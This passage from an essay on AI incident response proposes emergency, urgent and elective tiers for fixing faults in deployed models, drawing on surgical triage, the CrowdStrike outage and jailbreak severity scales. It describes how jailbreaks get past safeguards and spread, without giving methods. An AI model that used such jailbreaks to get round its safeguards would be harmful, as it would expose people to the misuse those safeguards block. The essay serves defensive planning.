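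The clearest case of a hasty change doing harm at scale involves security software, not an AI model. CrowdStrike's software runs on its customers' computers and watches for attacks. SecurityWeek's *CrowdStrike Explains Why Bad Update Was Not Properly Tested* describes two kinds of update: "sensor content", which machines do not fetch from the cloud as they run, and "rapid response content". The company has good reason to want a fast way to send updates, because attackers keep changing their methods and late protection may be useless.

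At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a rapid update to Windows machines. According to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today’s Outage*, the update was meant to detect attackers misusing named pipes, which programs use to exchange data. The company reversed the change 78 minutes later, but by then the update had crashed more than eight million devices, as Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports.

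The reversal did little for machines that had already failed. Many kept crashing before they could download the corrected file, and CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* gave customers a manual workaround. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after a mistake that lasted little more than an hour. The number of sensors online normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so recovery was essentially complete.

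CrowdStrike's update was probably not urgent enough to justify the risk. The company's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes it as a routine update to gather data on possible new attack techniques, and nothing in that description suggests that a delay of a few hours would have mattered. Yet the company had relied on an automated "content validator" to approve such updates and had not tested how they behaved on running machines, as The Stack's *Fuzzing and staggering CrowdStrike post mortem suggests testing lessons learned* explains. A trial on a small group of computers would very likely have exposed the crash. The harm from waiting (H) was rising slowly, and an hour of testing would have greatly reduced the risk from the update (R).

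A faulty change to a hosted AI model should be easier to undo than a faulty update to software on customers' own machines, since customers have nothing to repair. But undoing the change doesn't reverse what the model has already done. If an AI agent, a model that takes actions on a user's behalf, has deleted a customer's files, restoring last week's version of the agent won't recover the files.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

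In August 2025 OpenAI made an elective change as quickly as if it were an emergency. GPT-4o had been the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days. On 7 August OpenAI launched GPT-4o's successor, GPT-5, and removed the older models from ordinary ChatGPT accounts as each account received GPT-5. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, noted that there was no deprecation period.

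Users protested within hours. By the next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. On 12 August he announced that it was available by default to all paying users, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reports that he promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

The timing made things worse because OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the obvious fallback, on the day its replacement malfunctioned. GPT-5 relied on an "autoswitcher" to choose which version of the model should answer each request, and the autoswitcher broke on launch day. As a result, GPT-5 "seemed way dumber", in Altman's words as reposted by Willison. Leaving GPT-4o in the menu for a few weeks would have let users switch back to it and let the company compare the two models.

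Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the protest over losing GPT-4o. About 13% described depending on the model for work, including one from a person in a creative business who called losing it without notice "a huge blow". About 27% expressed attachment to it as a companion or friend. Many objected to losing the choice of model, and posts that described the change as forced tended to frame the protest as a matter of users' rights.

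The posts are good evidence of what upset people, but weak evidence of how many were upset, because they came from only 381 accounts, all using the protest's own hashtag. Lai also warns that people may exaggerate their grief in public. It's not clear that every loss was a harm. OpenAI had listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements, and some users may be better off for having moved on. But the company restored GPT-4o within days, so it evidently didn't think the reliance was an emergency. It retired the model from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice by Wu's account, which barely counts as "plenty".

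### Notice periods for retiring a model

Businesses that use models through an API get more warning. Developers retire old models mainly to free resources for new ones. Anthropic's *Deprecation commitments* says that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. Waiting another month is usually not dangerous, so these retirements are elective, and the two companies publish minimum notice periods for them.

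OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, and at least three for specialised variants and image models. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. These periods apply unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline, so the policy separates elective retirements from more urgent ones. In practice, notice can be shorter than six months. OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that the remaining API versions of GPT-4o would shut down on 14 January 2027, three months later.

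Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets the minimum notice at 60 days for publicly released models, and the company keeps close to it. It announced the retirement of Claude Opus 4.5 on 23 November 2026 and will retire the model 60 days later. An earlier version of the document gave six months as the standard minimum. Neither company explains how it chose its figures. Since Anthropic has cut its minimum by two-thirds, the period probably reflects the company's costs as well as its customers' needs.

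Customers are supposed to use the notice period to test a replacement and switch to it. If they don't, a planned retirement looks to them like a sudden outage. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned users of its automation service that any workflow still calling Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 would fail after that date. Anthropic had announced the retirement two months before. In an emergency shutdown, every workflow that used those models would have failed on the first day.

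### Retraining, alerting and rolling back

A developer often has a model that is getting worse and several possible responses between emergency shutdown and planned retirement. In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (November 2026), Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues wrote a set of rules for choosing a response and tested them on small models that make a long series of predictions from data such as electricity records. These predictions deteriorate as conditions change and old patterns stop holding, a problem engineers call concept drift.

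Under the rules, a program retrains the model only if a statistical test has detected a change, enough correct answers have arrived to learn from, and accuracy has fallen by a set amount. If the test detects a change but either of the other conditions isn't met, the program alerts a person and leaves the current model running. A retrained model then goes through a trial release, known as a canary, in which it handles a fifth of the traffic and then all of it, with the old version held in reserve. The program restores the old version if the new model does clearly worse than the old one, if it does worse than always guessing the most common answer, or if the incoming data look corrupt.

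Each rollback starts a hold, during which the program may not simply try again. After corrupt data the hold is strict, and it ends only when the data have been clean for 200 items in a row or a long timer runs out. This resembles the intensive-care stage of damage control, when surgeons wait for the blood to clot again. After a rollback for poor performance the hold is softer, and an emergency override can end it early if four conditions are met together:

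- a minimum time has passed since the rollback;
- accuracy has dropped much further than the amount that normally permits retraining;
- enough correct answers are available;
- the data are clean.

The high bar for accuracy is there to stop the program from immediately repeating the update that has just failed.

These rules did not beat every simpler policy, although Sadeghian and colleagues had expected them to. When retraining counted as no worse than one wrong prediction, either a policy that retrained on a fixed schedule or one that retrained whenever it detected a change had the best average score on each of the 13 data streams. Removing the canary improved the score on 11 of them. When retraining counted a hundred times as much, the careful rules beat retraining on detection on five streams and the fixed schedule on six.

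On a stream of corrupted data built to test the rollbacks, they triggered as intended, but the policy still performed worse than plain retraining. The separate holds did better, but only on a stream that the researchers added after the original test had shown no benefit. On that stream, the holds let retraining resume while a single fixed waiting period kept it blocked.

The cautious approach did worse because it takes time. With the standard settings, one full cycle takes about 6,390 predictions, of which 2,690 are needed to collect enough correct answers and 3,700 for the canary. The outdated model serves most of the traffic for much of that period and keeps making mistakes. Here the testing often lowered R by less than the delay raised H.

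That result doesn't show that it is safe to rush out a change to a large language model. The scoring deducted one point for each wrong prediction, so a bad update lost only one point for each extra mistake, and no single error could do damage on the scale of the CrowdStrike update.

### Whether a pause is always the safe choice

Some people will object that all this applies to changes but not to pauses. They will argue that a developer in doubt should always pause, because a model that is switched off gives no dangerous answers. The developer can switch it back on if the alarm turns out to be false, whereas harm to a user may be permanent.

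Pausing a faulty model at once is right if users have a fallback, but it can be badly wrong if they don't. Suppose a model on a crisis line answers 1,000 callers an hour, and a fault in it leads to serious harm for one of them. If nobody else can take the calls, and five in every 1,000 unanswered callers come to serious harm, pausing the model raises the harm from one person an hour to five. If trained staff can take over, and only one in 5,000 of their callers comes to serious harm, the pause reduces it to one person every five hours.

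The fallback also changes how sure the developer has to be before pausing. Suppose the developer only suspects the fault, and the model does no serious harm if there is no fault. Pausing is better once the chance of a real fault exceeds one in five if staff are standing by, but without them it is worse even if the fault is certain.

O'Brien and colleagues want developers and their customers to agree on fallbacks in advance, especially where an interruption could hurt people, and to write them into contracts that also permit the correction. The fallback might be an earlier model, ordinary software or a human operator. They also advise developers to contact safety-critical customers first. But they caution that in some settings, such as a decision to launch nuclear weapons, limiting the AI's role from the start may be wiser than relying on a backup.

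The objection is strongest when the possible harm is catastrophic. In another of their scenarios, attackers get past a model's filters and obtain instructions for making an airborne form of rabies. The company considers keeping access open for approved customers but removes the model completely because attackers could break into those accounts. Safety-critical customers move to weaker systems or human operators. Some of them would be worse off, perhaps seriously, but the company is still right to pause because keeping the model available could lead to an epidemic.

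## Emergency, urgent and elective criteria for a deployed AI system

The company in the rabies scenario should pause its model within minutes. The company running the crisis line may have just as little time to act, but it should leave its model on if nobody else can take the calls. Staff are unlikely to work out both answers in the middle of the night, so a developer needs to write down its criteria before a fault appears.

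The criteria in the table below are a proposal, not an existing standard. They combine NCEPOD's surgical categories, the split between containment and repair in damage control surgery, and factors from published scales for jailbreaks and software flaws. Nobody has tested the combination, and the time limits are judgements.

| | Emergency | Urgent | Elective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for entry | The next hour could add serious harm that nobody can undo | Waiting for the next planned release would add real harm, but the next hour would add little | Waiting for the next planned release would add almost no harm |
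| Time to containment | Minutes if a measure is ready, an hour at most | Within a day, or three days if the harm is slow and steady | Usually none needed |
| Time to repair | Days if the model is fully paused, weeks if a narrow restriction is holding | Within about three weeks | On a date announced in advance |
| Evidence needed to act | A credible report that staff cannot immediately rule out | Staff have reproduced the fault or found it in usage logs | Tests comparing the new version with the current one |
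| What moves a case out of the tier | Down, if containment holds or the harm proves reversible | Up, if the harm speeds up, a safeguard fails or attackers learn of the fault. Down, if containment removes nearly all the harm | Up, if people start using the faulty feature or the date when harm would begin gets close |

An hour is slow by technical standards but fast by the standards of ordinary operations. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports that OpenAI can stop the output of an internal research job within 35 seconds of an order, although no customer depends on those jobs. Microsoft's engineers often needed more than a day to bring serious incidents in their language-model service under control.

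The three weeks for repair come from a single case. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier trained to block one reported jailbreak, a prompting technique that gets past a model's safeguards. The classifier was ready 18 days after a US export order led Anthropic to suspend the model, and it blocks that jailbreak in over 99% of cases. Retraining the model itself could take longer.

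### How the inputs set the tier

Staff first estimate how much harm the fault is causing now, despite the safeguards that still work. Whether that harm is rising or falling can matter more than its present rate, and staff need at least two measurements to tell. Suppose a model produces 20 dangerous answers a day and a classifier catches 18, so two reach users. A team that considered only this rate might leave the repair for the next release. But if attackers are spreading a way around the classifier and the number getting through doubles daily, 32 a day will reach users after four days.

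Reversible harm leaves more time to act, but often only until a deadline. For example, staff can correct the booking assistant's mistakes until the morning of the appointments, even if the wrong bookings have been accumulating for a week.

The evidence a developer needs depends on the measure it is considering. Let p be the chance that a reported fault is real, h the harm the fault does each hour if it is real, and c the harm the measure does each hour while staff check the report. If the measure stops the fault completely, using it is better than waiting when

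p × h > c, or p > c/h

For example, a reported fault might, if real, seriously harm four people an hour. If switching off one feature does as much harm as seriously harming 0.2 people an hour, it is worthwhile when the report has more than a 5% chance of being true. If pausing the whole model does as much harm as seriously harming three people an hour, the chance must be more than 75%. A single plausible complaint could therefore justify switching off the feature while engineers investigate, but not pausing the model. The calculation assumes that the developer can reverse the measure if the report is false.

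Doree, writing on what the NCEPOD categories mean for anaesthetists, notes that urgency also affects how much assessment comes before surgery, and that urgent cases leave time for relevant tests. Likewise, a developer can reproduce an urgent fault before fixing it, but in an emergency the developer should contain the fault before finishing the diagnosis.

The disruption a pause would cause should influence which measure the developer chooses, but not how soon it acts. If it counted towards the urgency tier, no fault in a model with enough dependent customers could be classed as an emergency. A developer can often find a measure with a low R, such as blocking one feature, so the growth of H can set the deadline. The fault on the crisis line with no fallback is still an emergency, and within the hour the company has to find people to answer the phones.

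After containment, the disruption caused by the pause also affects how quickly engineers should finish the repair, because it accumulates until the repair is ready. A full pause hurts every user each day, so they should hurry, but a restriction that few people notice can stay in place while they test properly.

### One rollback in three tiers

NCEPOD used hemicolectomy to show that the same operation can be immediate, urgent, expedited or elective. The tiers for AI should also allow the same action to fall into any of them. Rollback is a good action to test this with because engineers do nearly the same work each time. In each of the invented cases below, an update has caused a fault that the previous version does not have.

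| Fault in the new version | Tier | When to roll back |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent sometimes deletes customers' files, including backups | Emergency | At once, for everyone |
| A scheduling assistant misreads dates written in one format, so some reminders arrive a day late | Urgent | Within a day, after checking that the old version is safe to restore |
| Answers are longer than most customers like | Elective | On an announced date, if customers still prefer the old version |

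Checking the old version matters in the urgent case because it may have faults of its own. If the update also closed a security hole, rolling back will reopen it. When the system is deleting files, the developer may have to accept that risk, since more customers could lose their data during an hour of checking. When reminders are going out late, the developer can take the afternoon to check for such problems before rolling back.

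The agent's developer may be able to stop the losses faster than a rollback would by switching off the agent's ability to delete files. The rollback then becomes urgent instead of an emergency. The developer should still record that the fault began as an emergency, so that a later review can check whether the developer stopped the losses in time.

### Anthropic's jailbreak severity scale

In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for rating jailbreaks that help people carry out cyberattacks. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS, has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes, two for what it gives an attacker and two for how quickly it could become a real problem:

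- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score, 4, is for output that matches an expert's work or greatly speeds it up, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. Unreliable output scores lower, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the parts that work.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
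- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort an attacker who knows the technique needs to produce a working attack. A jailbreak that works on a single prompt scores high, and one that takes skilled prompting and many retries scores low.
- **Discoverability** is how easily attackers can get hold of the technique. A public technique gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential, gets 0.

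If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise the assessor adds the four scores, and the total gives a provisional level. Assessors may use their judgement to raise that level but not lower it. Anthropic lists three reasons for raising it, without ruling out others. The jailbreak may have produced something severe enough to need a response on its own, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software. There may be no way to fix the jailbreak soon. Or it may combine with other open findings into something worse.

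The second reason shows the difference between severity and urgency. A jailbreak that takes months to fix does no more harm in the next hour than one that takes a day, but it can do more harm in total because attackers can use it for longer, so a higher severity level makes sense. The long repair time affects urgency mainly by giving the developer a reason to contain the jailbreak in the meantime, since they can't count on a quick fix.

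### Equal totals with different urgency

The CJS level depends on a sum, so two jailbreaks with the same total can need very different responses. For example, two jailbreaks might score the same on breadth and ease of weaponisation. One gives attackers a large capability gain, but only a trusted researcher knows about it. The other gives a smaller gain but is on a public forum, and its higher discoverability score makes up the difference.

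Suppose the public jailbreak causes 50 units of harm a day. The secret one would cause 1,000 units a day if attackers had it, and each day they have a 1% chance of finding it.

| Length of delay | Expected harm from the secret jailbreak | Harm from the public jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10 | 50 |
| 10 days | about 530 | 500 |
| 30 days | about 4,230 | 1,500 |

A developer with only one engineer free today should assign them to the public jailbreak, although the secret one would do more harm over a month. The secret jailbreak is still urgent because its expected harm exceeds the public one's by the tenth day, and it becomes an emergency if the researcher's notes leak.

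Adding the scores makes sense if each one works roughly like a logarithm, because adding them is then equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities. Expected harm is roughly the number of attackers, times the attacks each can carry out, times the harm per attack. The approximation fails when one of those quantities is zero. A jailbreak that no attacker has does no harm today, however powerful it is, but with a discoverability score of 0 it still keeps its points from the other axes. That is sensible in a measure of severity, but a developer deciding what to fix first would have to look at the discoverability score separately.

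Anthropic's plan for responding to jailbreaks takes into account whether an attack is already under way, which none of the four axes cover. Its example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that someone is using to devastate power grids or banking systems. Anthropic says it will start deploying preliminary mitigations for such a jailbreak as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

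That plan resembles the emergency tier, with quick containment before a full repair. But waiting for confirmation is stricter than the evidence rule above. Waiting is reasonable before a full pause, which needs strong evidence, but it could be too slow for a measure that causes little disruption and that the developer can reverse an hour later.

Anthropic's draft gives no time limits for the levels, so two companies could both rate a jailbreak CJS-3 and fix it weeks apart. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave complains that developers dispute the severity of outsiders' findings and set their own timetables for updating safeguards. He leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release.

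### Why the Log4Shell score falls to zero

Log4Shell, a flaw in the widely used Java logging tool Log4j, became public in December 2021. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology gave it 10 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual scale for the severity of software flaws (Beraud, 2024).

Anthropic uses the Log4Shell flaw to illustrate capability gain. In its hypothetical example, a jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would count as severe. A jailbreak that got a present-day model to find the same flaw would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell and the capability gain is zero.

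The CVSS score measures how bad the software flaw is, whoever finds it, but a developer deciding whether to restrict a model needs to know how much harm the restriction would prevent. If attackers can get the same result from a free scanner, pausing the model hurts its users and barely slows the attackers. H should therefore include only the harm that acting sooner would avoid. Surgeons make a similar judgement when a patient is dying of something that an operation can't treat.

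This reasoning is weaker if the other tools are also AI models that someone could fix. Suppose five companies' models all have the same dangerous ability. Each company can point to the other four and score its own jailbreak as a capability gain of zero, so none of them fixes its model. Each score would be accurate for a company acting alone, even though the five could remove the ability by acting together. Public scanners don't raise this problem, since defenders need them and nobody plans to withdraw them.

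The comparison also works only for people who would switch to another tool. A patient who gets a wrong dose from a medical chatbot was not looking for another tool, so the right comparison is with whatever they would have done without the chatbot, which might have been to ask a pharmacist.

### CNAS's four axes

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published a competing set of four axes a few days before Anthropic's draft. Its *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) proposes that the US government use them to decide how to respond to a reported jailbreak. Three of the four correspond closely to Anthropic's.

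| What the axis measures | CJS | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous the newly available ability is | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request the technique works on | Breadth | Universality |
| How many people can get or reproduce it | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| How much work it takes to turn it into an attack | Ease of weaponisation | No separate axis |
| How long an interaction it works for | No separate axis | Depth |

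Depth ranges from a single reply to a conversation to a long series of actions by an AI agent. It is useful for judging urgency because it can change quickly. CNAS reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, developed a jailbreak for single replies from Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. A developer that rated such a jailbreak and didn't review it again for a week could be using the wrong tier for most of that time.

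CNAS wants officials to match the response to the risk, but it doesn't assign points or levels. It lists the options from weakest to strongest: patching the jailbreak, correcting the safeguards more broadly, giving access only to users with a verified identity, and cutting off public access. Officials could also lower H by acting outside the model, for instance by helping likely targets strengthen their security.

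A response's strength and speed can vary independently, though CNAS links the two when it recommends a "stronger, swifter response" to higher risk. A one-line patch may be due within the hour if attackers are using a jailbreak now, while a rule that users must verify their identity might take a month to introduce and still be right for a slower danger. In the three rollback cases, the strength of the response is the same and only the timing changes.

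Other scales give less information about timing. The security company 0DIN's Jailbreak Evaluation Framework measures how much prohibited content a model produces. Each module gives a score from 0 to 100, and these feed into an overall score from 0 to 10 for sorting reports (Thal, 2026). Two jailbreaks that produce the same text get the same score, even if one is secret and the other is spreading. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a scale modelled on CVSS that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and how easily people can deploy them (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

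### The SSVC decision tree

Software security teams spent years ranking flaws by CVSS score and found that the most severe flaws were often not the ones attackers used. Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites research in which choosing flaws by CVSS severity alone was no better a guide to risk than choosing at random. The score doesn't account for whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected system.

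One response, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, estimates the missing probability as the chance that attackers will use a particular flaw in the next 30 days. Resilient Cyber reports that it can help organisations cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work that ranking by CVSS requires. It is the closest of these scores to a measure of urgency, but it omits how much damage an attack would do to a given organisation.

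The Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) more closely resembles the surgical categories. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed it, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA now bases federal repair deadlines on it instead of CVSS. Organisations that install fixes work through a decision tree with questions about whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, how exposed the system is, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how badly it would affect people's safety and the organisation's work. Each combination of answers leads to one of four decisions.

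| SSVC decision | What the organisation does | Nearest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Puts everything available into the fix, stopping normal operations if necessary | Emergency |
| Out-of-cycle | Acts at the next opportunity, ahead of regular maintenance | Urgent |
| Scheduled | Fixes the flaw during regular maintenance | Elective |
| Defer | Does nothing for now | None |

The surgical categories have no equivalent of "defer" because NCEPOD measures time from the decision to operate, when the surgeon has already ruled out leaving the patient alone. An AI developer needs a "defer" category because it gets many reports that don't justify any change, including most jailbreaks at CJS-0. If it files them as elective, they will fill up the release schedule or staff will learn that elective faults never get fixed.

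A tree also avoids the problem of equal totals. Its designers choose the decision for each combination of answers separately, so they can stop a low answer to one question from cancelling a high answer to another. The tiers for AI fit into a short tree of the same kind:

1. Would fixing the fault do any good? If not, defer it.
2. Could the next hour add serious harm that nobody can undo? If so, it is an emergency.
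3. Would waiting for the next planned release add real harm? If so, it is urgent. If not, it is elective.

If attackers are using the public jailbreak to do serious and lasting damage, it counts as an emergency under the second question. The secret jailbreak is not an emergency, because an attacker is very unlikely to find it in the next hour, but it counts as urgent under the third question.

"Stakeholder-specific" means that organisations can reach different decisions about the same flaw. Resilient Cyber argues for treating jailbreaks this way, because the same technique is far more dangerous against a model that can control a company's live systems than against a customer-service chatbot. So customers can't all rely on the developer's tier. A developer might classify a flaw as urgent rather than an emergency because most of its customers use the model to draft emails, while a customer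 whose agent controls machinery should disconnect the agent immediately.

### Standard, normal and emergency changes

Many IT departments sort changes to their systems into three types, following ITIL, a widely used set of practices for running IT services. A standard change is routine and low-risk, and managers have approved it in advance, so staff can make it without asking. A normal change has to be assessed, approved and scheduled first. An emergency change can't wait for that process, so a smaller group approves it quickly, often with less testing.

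Standard, normal and emergency changes resemble elective, urgent and emergency surgery, but only the emergency categories correspond. Standard and normal changes differ in how much approval they need, and neither has a fixed speed. A standard change can be the fastest of the three because it needs no meeting. Restarting a server, as a standard change, might take two minutes at any hour, while a normal change to the same server might wait a week for approval.

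An AI developer can use this to prepare for emergencies by rehearsing a rollback, agreeing on the conditions for using it and approving it in advance. When an agent starts deleting files, the engineer on duty can then respond to an emergency fault with a standard change. Without that preparation, the engineer could spend much of the hour allowed for containment looking for somebody with the authority to approve the rollback.

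Approval in advance is safest for measures that are narrow and easy to undo, such as switching off file deletion. A new classifier probably doesn't qualify, however urgent the fault, because its effects on harmless requests depend on how engineers trained it. Approving a type of change in advance also doesn't show that each new instance is safe. CrowdStrike's faulty update, for example, was of a routine type.

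### Whether three tiers are too coarse

The "urgent" tier is arguably too broad. Under the proposed table, engineers may have to contain an urgent fault within a few hours or within three days, so two engineers could agree that a fault is urgent but have different deadlines in mind.

Hospitals have the same difficulty, so the laparotomy audit described in the Royal College of Anaesthetists' *Traffic lights for emergency theatre escalation* divides urgent cases into two grades. Staff evidently act on the distinction, because the median wait in the less urgent grade is more than twice as long as in the more urgent one.

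NCEPOD accepts that people could define more categories or subcategories, but considers it important that the classification stays "as simple as possible to use". Every extra category adds a boundary to disagree about, and staff have to choose between categories when they are busiest. An engineer with a failing model at 3 a.m. can probably tell an emergency from something that can wait until morning. Choosing between the fourth and fifth of eight levels would take longer and might not change what anyone did.

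The history of the categories gives this reply only limited support. In 2004, NCEPOD addressed the inconsistent sorting by rewriting the definitions, and it kept the number of categories at four. This suggests that clear wording matters at least as much as a short list.

A developer can keep three tiers and still be exact by giving every urgent fault its own deadline, such as "urgent, contain by 6 p.m. tomorrow". Staff use the tier to decide how much evidence they need and whom to wake, and the deadline to know when to finish. Splitting a tier is worthwhile only if staff would do something different in each half. NCEPOD's division between urgent and expedited surgery meets that condition because it determines whether surgeons may operate at night. A small AI company whose engineers all live in one city could use the same division, but a company with engineers on duty in three time zones needs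 it less.

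## When one fault reaches many users at once

The comparison with surgery is weakest when one fault reaches many users at once. A surgeon who waits another hour puts one patient at risk. Others with the same disease have tumours that grow at their own rates, and their own surgeons decide when to operate. If a developer waits an hour, the same fault keeps running for everyone who uses that version of the model.

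For one patient, the harm of waiting was a single curve, H. For many users, the simplest estimate multiplies three numbers. Suppose N people use the model each day, and the fault gives each of them a chance p of coming to harm that day. (In the evidence rule, p stood for the chance that a report is true. Here it is the chance of harm.) The average number of harms from a delay of T days is then

N × p × T

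This assumes that the number of people exposed to the fault stays the same. If exposure doubles every day, the first day costs N × p harms, the second twice as many and the third four times as many, which adds up to

N × p × (2^T − 1)

With 10 million users a day and a one-in-a-million chance of harm, the fault harms 10 people on the first day.

| Length of delay | Harms with steady exposure | Harms with exposure doubling daily |
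|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10 | 10 |
| 3 days | 30 | 70 |
| 5 days | 50 | 310 |
| 7 days | 70 | 1,270 |

When exposure doubles daily, each day does more harm than all the earlier days combined, so a developer that acts one day late more than doubles the total. Exposure can't keep doubling for long. By the seventh day this fault would be reaching 640 million people, and three or four days later there would be no new people left to reach. The formula is a guide only to the first few days, which is when the developer has to decide.

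### Faults too rare to notice

Someone who used this model every day could expect to be harmed once in about 2,700 years. Testers would have a 0.1% chance of seeing the fault in 1,000 test conversations, and would need about 3 million for a 95% chance. Yet the fault has about a 34% chance of harming at least one user within the next hour. If the harm is a death, the fault is an emergency, even though staff who read conversations one at a time would almost certainly find nothing wrong.

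In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that developers typically test a model on hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. They propose a way to estimate what the tests miss. A query that a model nearly always refuses may still get a harmful answer once in many thousands of tries, and researchers can measure that small probability directly. Jones and colleagues measured it for a few hundred queries, tracked how the highest values rose as they added queries, and extrapolated. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

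The forecasting method worked for up to about a thousand times as many queries as in the test. Going from a thousand test queries to a billion real ones is a millionfold increase, so a developer would have to extend the trend much further than anyone has checked. The developer would still learn more from the forecast than from a test that found no failures.

A tiny percentage of ChatGPT's users can be a large number of people. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some people are in more than one group. Zeff (2025) reported in *OpenAI says over a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* that ChatGPT had over 800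 million weekly users at the time. The first two percentages therefore each come to about 1.2 million people, and the third to about 560,000.

The figures show how many people in distress a faulty update could reach on its first day, though they do not show that ChatGPT harmed any of them. If an update made the model's replies slightly worse, and one in 1,000 of the people with signs of suicidal planning came to harm as a result, that would be 1,200 people a week, or about 1.5 in every million users.

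The developer might not see it in its statistics either. If the update pushed another 1,200 people into suicidal planning, the weekly total would rise by 0.1%, and OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures such rare events can change its figures significantly. OpenAI also has to accept some false alarms to detect a useful share of the real cases. The developer may therefore learn of a fault like this from complaints, news reports and doctors before it shows up in the usage logs.

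### Correlated failures

Copies of the same model will probably fail on the same questions, so their failures are correlated. Correlation doesn't change the average harm, but it can concentrate that harm in a single day. Ten million unrelated faults, each with a one-in-a-million daily chance of harming one person, would harm about 10 people a day. A single fault that appears only on one date might harm nobody for 99 days and 1,000 people on the hundredth, which is the same average. A helpline that could handle 10 extra callers a day could not handle 1,000.

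Models from different companies can also fail together, which weakens the case for using a rival's model as a fallback. When many decision-makers rely on the same model or very similar ones, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the formal theory to a 2021 paper by Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each organisation yet leave society worse off than independent, less accurate judgements would.

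Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of whether models are this similar, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On one leaderboard of 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, against 33% for random picking. On another, with 349 models, it happened 42% of the time, against 13% for random picking. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even those from different companies, which may make them worse backups for each other.

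Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers filling the same kind of job, each interviewing the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had ranked people independently and at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not every shared rejection was a mistake.

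Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because an event nobody could have foreseen pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that whether models agree too much depends on the baseline. Two models that both fail on hard questions will agree more than chance predicts, even if neither has influenced the other.

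The evidence is still strong enough to affect the choice of fallback. A rival's model can replace one whose servers have failed. But if a model gives bad medical advice, the rival's model may give the same advice, so a human or a simple rule-based program is a safer replacement.

### Four ways the harm can grow

The harm from a fault can grow because more people start using the faulty version, as when a developer is still rolling out an update or a product is gaining customers quickly. The developer controls this kind of growth almost completely. It can stop the rollout or cap the number of users, which is one of the measures O'Brien and colleagues list. Existing users stay exposed, but the harm stops accelerating.

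A jailbreak can spread even while the number of users stays the same. One person finds it, posts it on a forum, and others copy it. The developer can't withdraw the post, and a public warning may send more people looking for it. The spread stops when everyone who wants the technique has it, or when a new classifier blocks it. The doubling formula fits this kind of spread best.

Copies of an AI agent can repeat one error much faster than people can share a technique, because every copy has the fault when it is switched on. If 10,000 copies each perform 20 tasks an hour and delete the wrong file in one task out of 1,000, customers lose 200 files an hour. The harm can also compound if one copy uses another's faulty output. Staff may not be able to react in time, which is why O'Brien and colleagues suggest that some restrictions should trigger automatically when failures happen fast.

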